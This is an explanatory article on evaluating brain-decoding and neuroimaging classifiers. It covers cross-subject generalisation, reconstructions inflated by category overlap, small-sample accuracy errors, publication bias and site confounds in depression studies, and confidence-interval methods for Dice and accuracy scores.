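A decoder trained on one person scored 79% on that person but was close to useless on anyone else. Accuracy on new people rose steadily as more people were added to the training set, and had not levelled off at 167. Between 50 and 167 people, it gained about nine percentage points with each doubling. At that rate, matching the 82% would take two or three thousand people, though such trends often slow down.

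The 45% shows that the decoder generalises to new people, but only for films it was trained on. Kong and colleagues chose the test frames at random, so nearly every one has a neighbour in the training set from one second earlier or later. The decoder had learned how 167 other people responded to almost the same moment. It also used activity from the whole brain, and the films had soundtracks, so it may have relied partly on responses to the sound or the story. A stricter test would hold out an entire film as well as the ten people. The 82% has another problem because the brain activity paired with neighbouring frames comes from overlapping stretches of the same person's scan.

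Kong and colleagues also found that accuracy depends on who is in the training set. For one test subject, a decoder trained on the 20 people with the most similar brain responses scored 21%, while one trained on the 20 least similar scored 2%. For another, the figures were 21% and 8%. This could help explain why larger training sets work better, as they are more likely to include someone similar. But finding similar people in this way requires scans of the new person. The researchers also report a sex difference, which is much less certain. Training on 50 men instead of 50 women raised accuracy from 27% to 36% on one man and lowered it from 30% to 25% on one woman. With two test subjects and 100 frames, gaps of that size could easily be due to chance.

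Kong and colleagues then trained the decoder on six NSD participants and tested it on the other two. It picked the right photograph out of 300 1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for guessing. On two of the people in its training set, it scored 83% and 69%. They attribute the failure to the small number of training subjects, which is plausible given the table above. However, this test was also harder because the photographs were new as well as the people, so the number of training subjects can't explain the whole difference between 45% on the films and 1% on NSD.

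### How much data the new person supplies

Researchers use "cross-subject" for different tests. In *CHASMBrain*, Vo, Bui and colleagues (2026) present an encoding model that predicts NSD brain activity from photographs. They trained its main network on some participants, froze it, then fitted a new linear output layer to the target person's own training data. With persons 1 and 2 as the source and person 7 as the target, the correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.448, compared with 0.451 for a model trained entirely on person 7.

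Vo and colleagues conclude that the network has learned a visual representation that doesn't depend on the subject. The near-tie is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because person 7's data shaped the final model. The team also fitted simple linear models to each person, using features from a general-purpose image network and only that person's brain data. These averaged about 0.41 over four people, compared with 0.429 for the full model. Most of the 0.448 could therefore come from good image features and person 7's scans, with persons 1 and 2 contributing little. The paper reports transfer to only two people and gives no score without the refitted layer. Some refitting is hard to avoid when a model must predict individual voxels, but the result shows only that the network can be adapted to a new person.

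Other models need less data from the new person. MindEye2, a 2024 decoder, was trained on seven NSD participants and then fine-tuned on the eighth with a fortieth of the usual data. Kong and colleagues describe its performance as similar to that achieved by training on all the data. *Duala* (2026), however, reports that MindEye2's ability to match images to brain activity falls by 41% after fine-tuning on new people. *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) presents a model that needs no fine-tuning. Its parameters stay fixed, and it takes in a small set of pictures together with the new person's responses to them, much as a language model picks up a task from examples in a prompt. It reportedly works across scanners too. This would save a lot of training, but the new person still has to be scanned while looking at known pictures.

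The strictest version is zero-shot decoding for new people, in which the model gets nothing from the new person except the brain activity it has to decode. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) attempts this task and notes that responses to the same picture can differ markedly between people and even between repeated showings to one person. In *ZEBRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to separate the part of the brain signal that identifies the person from the part that carries the picture's meaning, and decode only the meaning. They report reconstructions comparable to those of fully fine-tuned models on several measures. So by late 2025, decoding a new person's brain activity without training on that person's data had become plausible. How much such reconstructions reveal about what the person saw depends on the measures used and on how closely the test pictures resemble the training pictures.

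### Test pictures that resemble training pictures

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, argue that some of the most impressive reconstructions come from recognising a familiar category and using an image generator to fill in the rest. They examined two methods that had produced realistic pictures from NSD data, Takagi and Nishimoto's method and Ozcelik and VanRullen's Brain-Diffuser. When they mapped the captions of the NSD photographs by meaning, they found only about 40 clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, with considerable overlap between the training and test sets. Many test photographs closely resembled training photographs, even in layout.

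They then checked whether the predicted CLIP features for a test photograph were closer to that photograph than to any of the 8,859 training photographs. The success rate was nearly zero. This test is very demanding when the training set contains close look-alikes, but features from a different network did moderately well on it. In another experiment, they removed a whole cluster from training and tested whether the decoder could still assign test photographs from that cluster correctly. Accuracy was often 0%, compared with 2.5% for guessing among 40 clusters. It was much higher when they trained on the same number of photographs without removing the cluster.

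The mathematics of linear regression helps explain this. For a new pattern of brain activity, the predicted features are

$$\hat{\mathbf y} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,\mathbf y_i,$$

where $\mathbf y_i$ are the features of the $i$-th training picture and the weights $m_i$ depend on the new brain activity. Every prediction is a weighted sum of training features. If those features fall into a few tight clusters, predictions tend to stay near them, whatever the person is looking at. In simulations, adding more training examples from the same clusters didn't solve the problem, but adding more clusters did. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, so a training set doesn't have to contain every kind of picture.

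A common measure of success can miss the failure. In pairwise identification, the decoder's output counts as correct if it is closer to the true picture than to another test picture. Suppose the test set has $k$ equally common categories, and a decoder always gets the category right but knows nothing else about the picture. Its expected score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\times 0.5 + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)\times 1.$$

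With 40 categories, a decoder could score 98.75% by identifying only the category, for example by drawing an arbitrary giraffe whenever someone sees a giraffe. A score that high could be mistaken for nearly perfect reconstruction.

Showing only the best outputs further weakens the evidence. Takagi and Nishimoto generated five images for each test photograph and showed the one most similar to the original. Shirakawa and colleagues scrambled the brain data so that it contained no information about the photographs, followed the same procedure, and still obtained convincing examples. The Brain-Diffuser study did not select images in this way, and a later report cited by Shirakawa and colleagues showed randomly chosen images.

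Both methods also did much worse on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test photographs come from categories absent from its training set. When people viewed simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic pictures of something else. An older method, iCNN, gave faithful results on both datasets. Deeprecon has only about 8,000 brain samples per person, compared with up to 30,000 in NSD, which may account for part of the drop. Researchers from the laboratory that ran this comparison also developed iCNN and Deeprecon, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

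The criticism is itself based on one person from each dataset, so it shows what can happen with these methods but not how often it happens across people or in newer decoders. The NSD split is a fair test of whether a decoder can recognise everyday scenes of familiar kinds, but a poor test of the stronger claim that it can reconstruct anything a person sees.

*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, warns that a powerful generator can turn a little information about an image's category into a photorealistic picture. It recommends running the decoder on input with no brain signal to see how much the generator produces by itself. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) explains that realism doesn't show that a reconstruction is genuine, because invented ones look equally realistic. Identifying the right picture among 100 is stronger evidence if the candidates are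 similar enough that knowing the category doesn't help. In such a test, a genuine reconstruction might pass 90% of the time and an invented one 1%, so a pass would be 90 times as likely if the reconstruction were genuine.

Testing NSD decoders on pictures unlike their training photographs would also help, and researchers can now do this without scanning anyone else. The NSD participants viewed synthetic images in a separate session, and *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (Gifford, Cichy and colleagues, 2025) presents such data for this purpose. The data come from the same eight people, though, so a decoder that does well on this test could still fail on someone new.

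## How far accuracy strays with tens of test subjects

Studies that diagnose psychiatric or neurological illness from scans usually test more people than decoding studies do, often between 20 and a few hundred. This can still be too few to estimate accuracy reliably. The model is only scored right or wrong on each person, so a precise estimate of accuracy takes many more people than a precise estimate of an average Dice score.

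### The binomial standard error

Suppose a trained model is right about a proportion $p$ of the population. Let $X_i$ be 1 if it is right about test subject $i$ and 0 if it is wrong. The expected value of $X_i$ is $p$, and since $X_i^2 = X_i$, its variance is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. The accuracy on a test set is the average of $n$ such values. If the subjects are independent, averaging divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error is

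$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The table shows how far measured accuracy strays with tens of test subjects when a model's true accuracy is 75%. Errors are in percentage points and are calculated with the normal approximation.

| Test subjects | Standard error | 5th to 95th percentile | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.7 | ±16 | ±19 |
| 50 | 6.1 | ±10 | ±12 |
| 100 | 4.3 | ±7 | ±8 |
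| 300 | 2.5 | ±4 | ±5 |
| 800 | 1.5 | ±2.5 | ±3 |

With 20 test subjects, the measured accuracy will be more than 16 percentage points above or below the true accuracy in one test out of ten. Halving the error requires four times as many subjects, and a 95% confidence interval of ±3 points requires about 800 subjects.

Estimating a mean Dice score takes far fewer test subjects than estimating accuracy. If Dice scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.08, ten people give a standard error of about 0.025. A team would need about 290 people to measure an accuracy of 75% that precisely.

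Unequal groups make balanced accuracy less precise, since the smaller group contributes half of the score. If the model is equally accurate in both groups, a test set of 80 volunteers and 20 patients gives the same precision as 64 people split evenly.

### Errors in real neuroimaging data

The formula describes a fixed model tested on independent people, which is close to the best case. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) shows that errors tend to be larger in practice. It draws on an experiment in which Varoquaux and his colleagues split neuroimaging datasets in half, estimated a model's accuracy by cross-validation on one half, and tested the model on the other. The cross-validation estimate had about a 5% chance of being 10 points too high and another 5% chance of being 10 points too low.

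Some of that disagreement must come from the second half, which is also a finite sample, so Varoquaux ran simulations in which he could test each classifier on 10,000 new cases. With 100 cases for cross-validation, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the error were about 10 percentage points from zero for leave-one-out and 8 for repeated random splits, compared with 7 from the formula. With 30 cases, they were 19 points from zero for leave-one-out and 15 for repeated random splits. The errors were very similar when he replaced the trained classifier with the best possible fixed rule, so they came mainly from the small number of test cases, not from unstable training.

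Varoquaux also collected sample sizes for 642 studies from several reviews and a literature search, and the median was 89. Some studies counted trials instead of people, so the typical number of people was probably lower.

A public contest on diagnosing schizophrenia from MRI shows how much the choice of test subjects can matter. The organisers split 144 people into 86 for training, 30 for a public test set and 28 for a private one. The same method's public and private scores typically differed by up to about 15 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent and about equal in size, dividing this difference by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the error of a single score, about 11 points. Varoquaux suggests dividing by 2 instead, which gives too small an error under those assumptions. The 11-point figure is still rough, because the contest scored every method on the same 58 people.

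Small samples also give researchers more room to find a good result by trying different analyses. To demonstrate this, Varoquaux took fMRI data from one person who had looked at faces and places over 12 sessions. He swapped the two labels in every other session, so no decoder should have scored above 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard pipelines, which differed only in classifier, number of voxels and amount of smoothing.

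With all 12 sessions, the pipelines scored between 44% and 52%. With six sessions the best score was 57%, and with four it was 71%. A researcher who had only those four sessions and reported the best pipeline would have claimed successful decoding when there was no signal to decode. Applying the binomial formula would have done little to reveal the error, because scans from the same session aren't independent.

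### Changing the training set and the test set separately

In a small study, the training and test sets are both small, and cross-validation mixes their effects. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) separated these effects in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*.

In a 2018 competition, 49 teams tried to distinguish people with major depression from healthy volunteers using structural MRI. The winner's balanced accuracy on 448 people held back for testing was 65%, whereas many smaller studies had reported accuracies of 80% or more. The standard error of the winning score is about two percentage points, so bad luck can't explain a gap that large.

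Flint and colleagues took equal numbers of patients and volunteers, 1,868 people in all. They described each brain by the amount of grey matter in 58,255 voxels and trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary. Its accuracy was 61%. They then imitated small studies by drawing people at random, 1,000 times for every sample size from 4 to 150, in three ways:

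- To imitate a whole small study, they used leave-one-subject-out cross-validation on each sample.
- To isolate the training set, they trained a new model on each sample and tested all the models on 300 people.
- To isolate the test set, they trained one model on 1,254 people and tested it on each sample.

The table shows the results for samples of 20 and 100, in percentages.

| What changed between draws | People drawn | Mean accuracy | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation |
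|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole study | 20 | 56 | 10 | 95 | 15 |
| The whole study | 100 | 60 | 35 | 81 | 6 |
| The training set | 20 | 59 | 32 | 69 | 7 |
| The training set | 100 | 64 | 51 | 70 | 3 |
| The test set | 20 | 67 | 35 | 95 | 11 |
| The test set | 100 | 66 | 51 | 79 | 4 |

One fixed model's accuracy ranged from 35% to 95% across 1,000 draws of 20 test subjects. Those are the extremes, and a typical error is closer to the standard deviation of 11 points. When models were trained on 20 people and tested on 300, none scored above 69%. The very high scores therefore came from testing on few people, although training on few people could also make the model worse.

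Flint and colleagues repeated the test-set analysis with 48 other pipelines and got comparable results, so the pattern didn't depend on this particular classifier. They also tried a dummy classifier that guessed without using the scans, and its accuracy ranged from 15% to 85% on test sets of 20 people.

They go further and say that accuracy stopped improving once the training set reached 30 people, but their own figures show average accuracy rising slowly, from 61% with 30 training subjects to 64% with 100. More training data might help a great deal in a task with a stronger or more complicated signal, as it did when Kong and colleagues decoded films from new people's brain activity.

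### A 13% chance that looks too high

Flint and colleagues report that with 100 test subjects, their fixed model still had a 13% chance of reaching 70% accuracy. This seems inconsistent with the mean accuracy of 61% and standard deviation of 4 points that they report in the same paragraph. By those figures, 70% is more than two standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of reaching it should be about 1%.

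Supplementary tables in the preprint of the same title (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2019) explain the discrepancy. The 61% comes from one group of roughly 300 people, but the researchers drew all the small test sets from a different group of 300, on which the same model averaged 66%. A score of 70% is only one standard deviation above 66%, so the chance of scoring at least that high is about 16%.

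The tables also seem to count only scores strictly above each threshold, although their headings include the threshold itself. For the dummy classifier with 20 test subjects, they list a 2% chance of reaching 70%. Guessing by tossing a fair coin gives at least 14 correct answers out of 20 5.8% of the time, and at least 15 correct 2.1% of the time, so the 2% must refer to 15 or more. Counting only scores above 70% also lowers the expected figure for the real model from 16% to about 12%, close to the reported 13%. The paper therefore understates the risk with 20 test subjects. Its 30% chance of reaching 70% appears to be the chance of reaching 75%, and the chance of reaching 70% was about 48%.

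The 13% is therefore correct for that group of 300, but the group was probably easier to classify than average. Models trained on 100 people averaged 64% on it, whereas leave-one-subject-out on random samples of 100 from the whole dataset averaged 60%. The fixed model's chance of getting at least 70 out of 100 new people right is about 4% if its true accuracy is 61%, and about 23% if it is 66%. Even 300 test subjects are too few to tell which of these accuracies is closer to the truth, since a five-point difference between two groups of that size is only about 1.3 standard errors.

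### How symmetric errors inflate a literature

Sampling error is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, so the average would be about right if researchers published every result. But low scores are less likely to be published, because a team that gets 52% accuracy may change its pipeline and try again, or drop the project, and journals prefer positive findings.

Suppose many teams test models whose true accuracy is 61%, and each team publishes only if its model does significantly better than guessing in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

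| Test subjects | Lowest significant accuracy | Share of teams that reach it | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 15% | 78% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% | 68% |
| 100 | 59% | 70% | 63% |
| 500 | 54% | nearly all | 61% |

Every model in this example has a true accuracy of 61%, but published accuracy falls from 78% to 61% as studies get larger. With 20 test subjects, 61% isn't statistically significant, so no team can publish it.

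Chance correlations are largest in small samples, and the largest ones are the most likely to be significant and therefore published. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Breaking down the winner's curse*, in The Transmitter, describes how a team that published a 2022 paper in *Nature* encountered it in scans of 2,000 children from the ABCD study. The average map of brain connections was almost identical in the two halves of the sample, but maps of how connections related to intelligence differed greatly, even with 1,000 children in each half. The team stresses that the problem applies to weak differences between people. For large effects, such as the response of the visual cortex to a checkerboard, one participant may be enough.

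Small samples also make EEG findings less reliable. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* (2026) compares patients with healthy people in random subsamples of a large dataset. For autism and ADHD, the median sample size at which 95% of subsamples showed a significant difference was about 480, while EEG studies often have 20 to 30 people per group. The figure is specific to that dataset and isn't a recommended minimum, but it suggests many small studies find a significant difference only when chance has exaggerated it.

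In published studies, accuracy falls as samples grow. Flint and colleagues cite an analysis in which a study's sample size and its balanced accuracy had a correlation of −0.34 for schizophrenia, −0.32 for depression and −0.43 for ADHD. Varoquaux found the same trend in most of the reviews he combined. One set of depression studies was an exception, but it included no large samples. He also admits that some of his own promising results did not carry over to other datasets.

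### Whether larger cohorts are harder to classify

Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, offer another possible explanation besides selective publication. They argue that larger studies score lower mainly because their patients are more varied. A small study can recruit people of similar age, at the same stage of illness, who live near one hospital, but a large one has to relax its criteria. In the structural MRI studies of schizophrenia they examined, small samples reached accuracies of 90% or more. The best accuracies began to fall at about 50 people per group and were below 70% in studies with more than 150.

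They describe a classifier by a ratio, $d$, which is the gap between its average outputs for patients and for healthy people, divided by the spread of outputs within each group. If the outputs are normally distributed with equal spread, the accuracy is $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose there are two kinds of patient, who share a fraction $f$ of the brain differences that a linear model uses. A model trained on one kind and tested on the other has its ratio reduced to $f d$. A model trained and tested on an even mixture has it reduced to

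$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{1+f}{2}}.$$

With $d = 2$, a model trained and tested on a uniform group is 84% accurate. If the two kinds of patient share half of the relevant differences, accuracy is 81% in the mixture and 69% when a model trained on one kind is tested on the other. On this account, the small studies' high scores were genuine but applied only to a narrow group.

Schnack and Kahn's evidence doesn't separate the effect of varied patients from luck. They found that two of the smaller studies lost more than 10 points of accuracy when tested on an independent sample, while a study with 120 people per group lost only one. Varied patients would produce that pattern, but so would selective publication, because a lucky score tends to fall on a second test. Their curve matches the published decline only if the subgroups in a large sample share none of the relevant brain differences, which is an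 extreme assumption. They note that Alzheimer's studies stay accurate in large samples, and suggest that those patients are more alike. Selective publication would also explain this. A model that is truly 90% accurate will get a significant result in about 99% of tests on 20 people, so its publication would rarely depend on a lucky score.

Flint and colleagues object that very high scores appeared in their random samples, which were no more uniform than the full dataset, and that the dummy classifier's scores fell far from 50% by chance, although it ignored the patients' data. This shows that chance alone can produce such scores, but it doesn't rule out that patient variety also contributes, because 20 people drawn at random from a mixed cohort are not like 20 people whom one clinic chose by strict criteria.

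A more direct test is whether accuracy improves in more uniform groups. Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning*, using structural scans of 5,365 people from 30 cohorts. They divided patients by sex, age when the illness began, number of episodes and use of antidepressants, and expected accuracy to rise, but it stayed close to chance. Patients could still differ in ways that these four variables miss, but the result counts against the idea that small studies succeeded just by recruiting similar people.

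The best way to settle this would be to test a small study's model on new patients from the same clinic, recruited by the same criteria. The original score should hold up if it was genuine but limited to similar patients, and fall if it was due to luck.

Poor measurement may also keep accuracy down in large samples. *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* notes that brain measures and symptom ratings can both be unreliable, but expresses doubt that better reliability alone would raise effect sizes enough. Unreliable measurement could explain why large studies find weak effects, but not why small studies with the same kinds of measurement report strong ones.

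### Depression in thousands of scans

Large datasets can also mislead, because a model may recognise the hospital instead of the illness. In Belov and colleagues' dataset, four cohorts contained only patients, while three-quarters of the largest cohort were healthy. A model that can tell the cohorts apart can therefore use those proportions to predict who is ill. When every cohort contributed to both the training and test data, balanced accuracy was about 62%. It fell to about 52% after the researchers statistically removed differences between sites.

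The 61% accuracy that Flint and colleagues found is open to the same doubt. One of their three scanners was used for 512 people from one group and 285 from the other, while the other two were used for more people from the second group. Guessing the diagnosis from the scanner alone would be right for 1,161 of the 1,868 people, or 62%. Flint and colleagues report that the mix of scanners in a training set explained less than 1% of the variation in test accuracy. But that check compares training sets with different mixes, and a model could learn to recognise the scanner from nearly all of them. This doesn't affect their findings about sampling error, which don't depend on what the model had learned.

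Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2025), in *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth*, used a more detailed description of the brain's surface and a deep network to classify depression in 7,012 people from 31 sites. On sites that had supplied no training data, the deep network had a balanced accuracy of 51% and a support vector machine 53%. When every site contributed to both the training and test data, the figures were 58% and 55%. With so many people, the standard error from sampling individuals is less than one point, but 31 sites are a much smaller sample of hospitals. The researchers conclude that diagnosing depression with these features and classifiers is not feasible. They also cite an earlier model that scored 75% in a small sample and 54% in UK Biobank.

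Functional MRI has done somewhat better. In *Multi‐Site Transfer Classification of Major Depressive Disorder*, Su, Qin and colleagues (2026) assembled data on 3,335 people from 33 sites and kept 2,325 people from 23 sites after exclusions. Their network, which treats the brain as a graph of connected regions, was 62.1% accurate on sites left out of training and 65.6% accurate when they pooled the sites. Accuracy rose as they drew larger random samples from the pooled data, as expected with more training data. Across published studies, accuracy instead tends to fall as sample size grows.

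Su and colleagues' abstract gives a higher figure, 70.1%. They used ten-fold cross-validation within each site, adapting the network to 90% of that site's people and testing it on the rest. With a fixed amount of extra training, average accuracy was 66.8%. It reached 70.1% only when they chose the stopping point with the highest validation accuracy for each site. They don't describe a separate validation set, so they probably based this choice on the test subjects. If so, the increase is at least partly the result of leakage.

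The same approach identified people's sex with 87% accuracy in a multi-site dataset of 8,474 people, so accuracy can stay well above 60% in a large, mixed sample when the signal is strong. For depression, the signal in these scans is either weak or of a kind that current models can't use.

Small studies still supply much of the evidence in psychiatric imaging. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* (2026), a systematic review, found that most of its studies had fewer than 100 participants, and some had between 6 and 22. *Structural and Functional Neuroimaging Biomarkers as Predictors of Psychosis Conversion* (Martinotti, Piro and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of people at high risk of psychosis. It reported that models combining several types of scan predicted who would become ill with 78–85% accuracy. The review discussed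 publication bias but didn't test for it statistically, because it hadn't pooled the results.

Across those 25 studies, 627 of 2,436 people developed psychosis, or about 25 per study. If a model correctly identifies 80% of 25 such people, the standard error of that figure is 8 percentage points. In a group with this mix of outcomes, the baseline for overall accuracy is 74% rather than 50%, because a model could reach 74% by predicting that nobody would become ill.

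## Confidence intervals and model comparisons on small test sets

Scores from two or more test subjects are enough to estimate how far their average may lie from the true one, but few medical imaging papers include this estimate. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image analysis. More than half (54.8%) gave no measure of variability, and only one gave confidence intervals, but 83% claimed to outperform the state of the art.

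The test sets were often small. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) report in a follow-up paper, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, that the median segmentation test set had 62 images and that a quarter had 25 or fewer. El Jurdi, Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation*, surveyed 133 papers on 3D segmentation from three journals and found a median test set size of 25 and a minimum of one. Eleven of the 133 papers gave a confidence interval or standard error.

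### The spread of scores and the uncertainty of their mean

The figure after a plus-or-minus sign in a segmentation paper is usually a standard deviation. If a model's Dice score is 0.87 ± 0.10, where 0.10 is the standard deviation across test subjects, individual scores typically lie about 0.10 from the average. This helps a surgeon judge how badly the model might do on the next patient. The standard deviation doesn't shrink as the test set grows, because people differ just as much in a sample of a thousand as in a sample of ten.

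The uncertainty of the mean shrinks as more people are tested. If $s$ is the standard deviation across $n$ independent people, the standard error of their average is $s/\sqrt{n}$. With $s = 0.10$, that is 0.032 for ten people and 0.003 for a thousand. Mistaking the standard deviation for the standard error makes the average seem much less certain than it is, and the opposite mistake makes the model seem to work almost equally well on everybody.

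Readers often can't tell what a reported standard deviation measures. Of the MICCAI papers that reported one, 62% didn't explain how they calculated it. In *False Promises*, Christodoulou and colleagues count only five segmentation papers that clearly reported the standard deviation across an independent test set. Others reported it across training runs, as Yang's thesis did for MRBrainS18, or across cross-validation folds.

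To get a 95% confidence interval for a mean Dice score, researchers usually multiply the standard error by a number from Student's t distribution:

$$\bar Y \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ is close to 1.96 in a large test set and larger in a small one, because $s$ is then a rough estimate. The table shows the interval when the standard deviation across people is 0.10.

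| Test subjects | Multiplier | 95% interval around the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | ±0.90 |
| 3 | 4.3 | ±0.25 |
| 5 | 2.8 | ±0.12 |
| 10 | 2.3 | ±0.07 |
| 62 | 2.0 | ±0.025 |
| 250 | 2.0 | ±0.012 |

With two people in the test set, the confidence interval covers nearly the whole range of possible Dice scores, and with only one person it can't be calculated. At the median MICCAI test set size of 62, a reported Dice score of 0.87 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.845 to 0.895.

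### Intervals for accuracy

Accuracy needs a different formula because each person contributes only a right or wrong answer. Textbooks often start with the Wald interval, which is the observed accuracy $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 binomial standard errors. If a model classifies 18 of 20 people correctly, the interval runs from 77% to 103%. If it gets all 20 right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though 20 correct answers can't show that the model never errs.

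The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For each possible true accuracy $p$, it calculates the standard error that a model with that accuracy would have, and keeps $p$ if the observed accuracy is within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two end points gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

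For 18 out of 20, the interval is 70% to 97%. For 20 out of 20, it is 84% to 100%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead. Its lower end is the accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of doing at least as well as this one did, and its upper end is the accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of doing at least as badly. For 18 out of 20, the interval runs from 68% to 99%. For an unbroken run of $n$ successes, the lower end is $0.025^{1/n}$, the two-sided version of the bound given earlier for such runs. Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, but usually more often than that, so they are wider than they need to be.

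### Resampling people

The bootstrap works for almost any score, including those with no convenient formula. With 30 test subjects, a researcher draws 30 of them at random with replacement, so that some people appear twice or more and others not at all, and calculates their average score. After about 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives the percentile bootstrap interval. The model doesn't have to run again, because the researcher only resamples existing scores. El Jurdi and colleagues needed about half a second on a laptop to do this.

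To compute a bootstrap confidence interval, the researcher has to resample people, keeping all of each person's scans, slices and voxels together. Resampling the 100,000 voxels of a single test brain gives an extremely narrow interval that ignores differences between people. With only one person in the test set, resampling people draws that person every time and gives an interval of zero width, which is just as misleading but easier to notice.

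Bootstrap confidence intervals are also unreliable for very small cohorts. With two people, a quarter of the resamples contain only the lower scorer and a quarter contain only the higher scorer, so the "95%" interval runs from one score to the other. If scores are spread symmetrically around the true average, this interval misses it half the time, because both people fall on the same side. With three people, the interval still runs from the lowest score to the highest, and it misses the true average a quarter of the time.

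The problem is milder with ten people, but the bootstrap interval is still about 18% narrower than the t interval, partly because it doesn't use the t interval's larger multiplier and partly because resampling slightly understates the standard deviation.

### Coverage in simulated test sets

A method's coverage is the share of test sets for which its interval contains the true score. Nobody can check this on one test set, because the true score is unknown, so André and colleagues simulated test sets from real results. They used 12 segmentation tasks from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, five of them on brain MRI, and 12 classification tasks on other kinds of medical image, such as X-rays and photographs of skin. Each set of tasks came with 19 trained models.

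For each model and task, they smoothed the model's real scores (or, in classification, its raw outputs) into a continuous distribution and treated that distribution as the truth. They drew 10,000 artificial test sets at each size, from ten cases upward, computed an interval from each set, and counted how many intervals contained the true value. The table gives typical results for intervals that should have 95% coverage.

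| Method | Used for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| t interval | Mean scores | Best on very small sets, with 92.5% coverage for mean Dice at ten cases |
| Percentile bootstrap | Almost any score | 88–89% for mean Dice at ten cases, then dependable in nearly every setting |
| BCa bootstrap | Almost any score | Good for means, but fails for medians |
| Basic bootstrap | Almost any score | Lowest coverage in most settings |
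| Wilson | Accuracy | Close to 95% even at ten cases |
| Wald | Accuracy | Poor |
| Clopper–Pearson | Accuracy | Above 95%, with wider intervals |
| Hoeffding | Scores with fixed limits | Typically over three times as wide as the t interval |

The basic bootstrap reflects the percentile interval around the observed score, which shifts it in the wrong direction when the scores are skewed. The shift averaged only 0.003 but lowered coverage by about two percentage points. The BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated") bootstrap corrects for skew using the changes in the result when each case is left out in turn. This works for a mean, but a median can take at most three different values when one case is left out, so the correction is little better than noise, and coverage fell as the test set grew. BCa is the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library, so researchers who use SciPy to bootstrap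 an interval around a median Dice score will get this faulty correction unless they select another method.

The better methods soon perform similarly as test sets grow. For means, the BCa bootstrap was as reliable as the t interval from about 50 cases, and the percentile bootstrap was nearly as reliable. For accuracy, the Wilson interval's advantage mattered only up to about 25 cases.

The number of cases needed depends more on the score than on the method. The next table gives André and colleagues' typical numbers of cases for the percentile bootstrap to reach at least 92.5% coverage and to produce an interval 0.05 wide (about ±0.025).

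| Score | Cases for adequate coverage | Cases for a width of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice | about 25 | about 250 |
| AUC | about 25 | more than 1,000 |
| Balanced accuracy | about 50 | about 1,000 |
| Average surface distance | about 75 | not comparable (a distance) |

Average surface distance is the typical gap between the predicted outline and the reference. It has no upper limit, so a few very poor segmentations produce a long tail of large values. More skewed scores require more cases for their confidence intervals, and average surface distance required about 125 for a quarter of the models and tasks.

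An interval can have adequate coverage and still be too wide to be useful. At ten cases, the median width was about 0.2 for segmentation scores and 0.5 for classification scores.

No interval method works well when failures are rare. Suppose a segmentation model scores about 0.90 on 95% of people, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0.10 on the rest. Its true average is 0.86. A test set of ten people has a 60% chance of including none of the failures, and the t interval will then be about 0.90 ± 0.02, which excludes the true average. André and colleagues found that outliers of this kind caused the worst coverage among the segmentation tasks. Coverage was also poor in a skin-lesion task in which 98% of the cases belonged to one class. For most models that were about 98% accurate, percentile intervals from 50 cases had a coverage of only 57–59%. At that accuracy, more than a third of 50-case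 test sets contain no errors, and the bootstrap then returns a single point at 100%.

The simulations may be somewhat optimistic, because if the real test set behind a simulation contained none of a model's rare failures, the simulated test sets couldn't contain any either. André and colleagues also drew every case independently, and they warn that ordinary intervals will generally be too narrow when a test set includes several images from one patient.

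### How wide the intervals are for brain MRI

El Jurdi and colleagues measured confidence interval widths for two brain tasks from the Decathlon. For each task, they trained nnU-Net, a standard segmentation network that adjusts its own settings to the dataset, on 100 cases and validated it on another 50. That left 110 test cases for outlining the hippocampus and 334 for brain tumours. They reported results for one region per task, the front of the hippocampus and the swelling around the tumour.

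The network's mean Dice score was 89.7 (out of 100) for the hippocampus, with a standard deviation of 2.8 across cases. For the tumour region, the mean was 80.3 and the standard deviation was 11.9. The researchers then drew 100 random test sets of each smaller size and calculated the average confidence interval.

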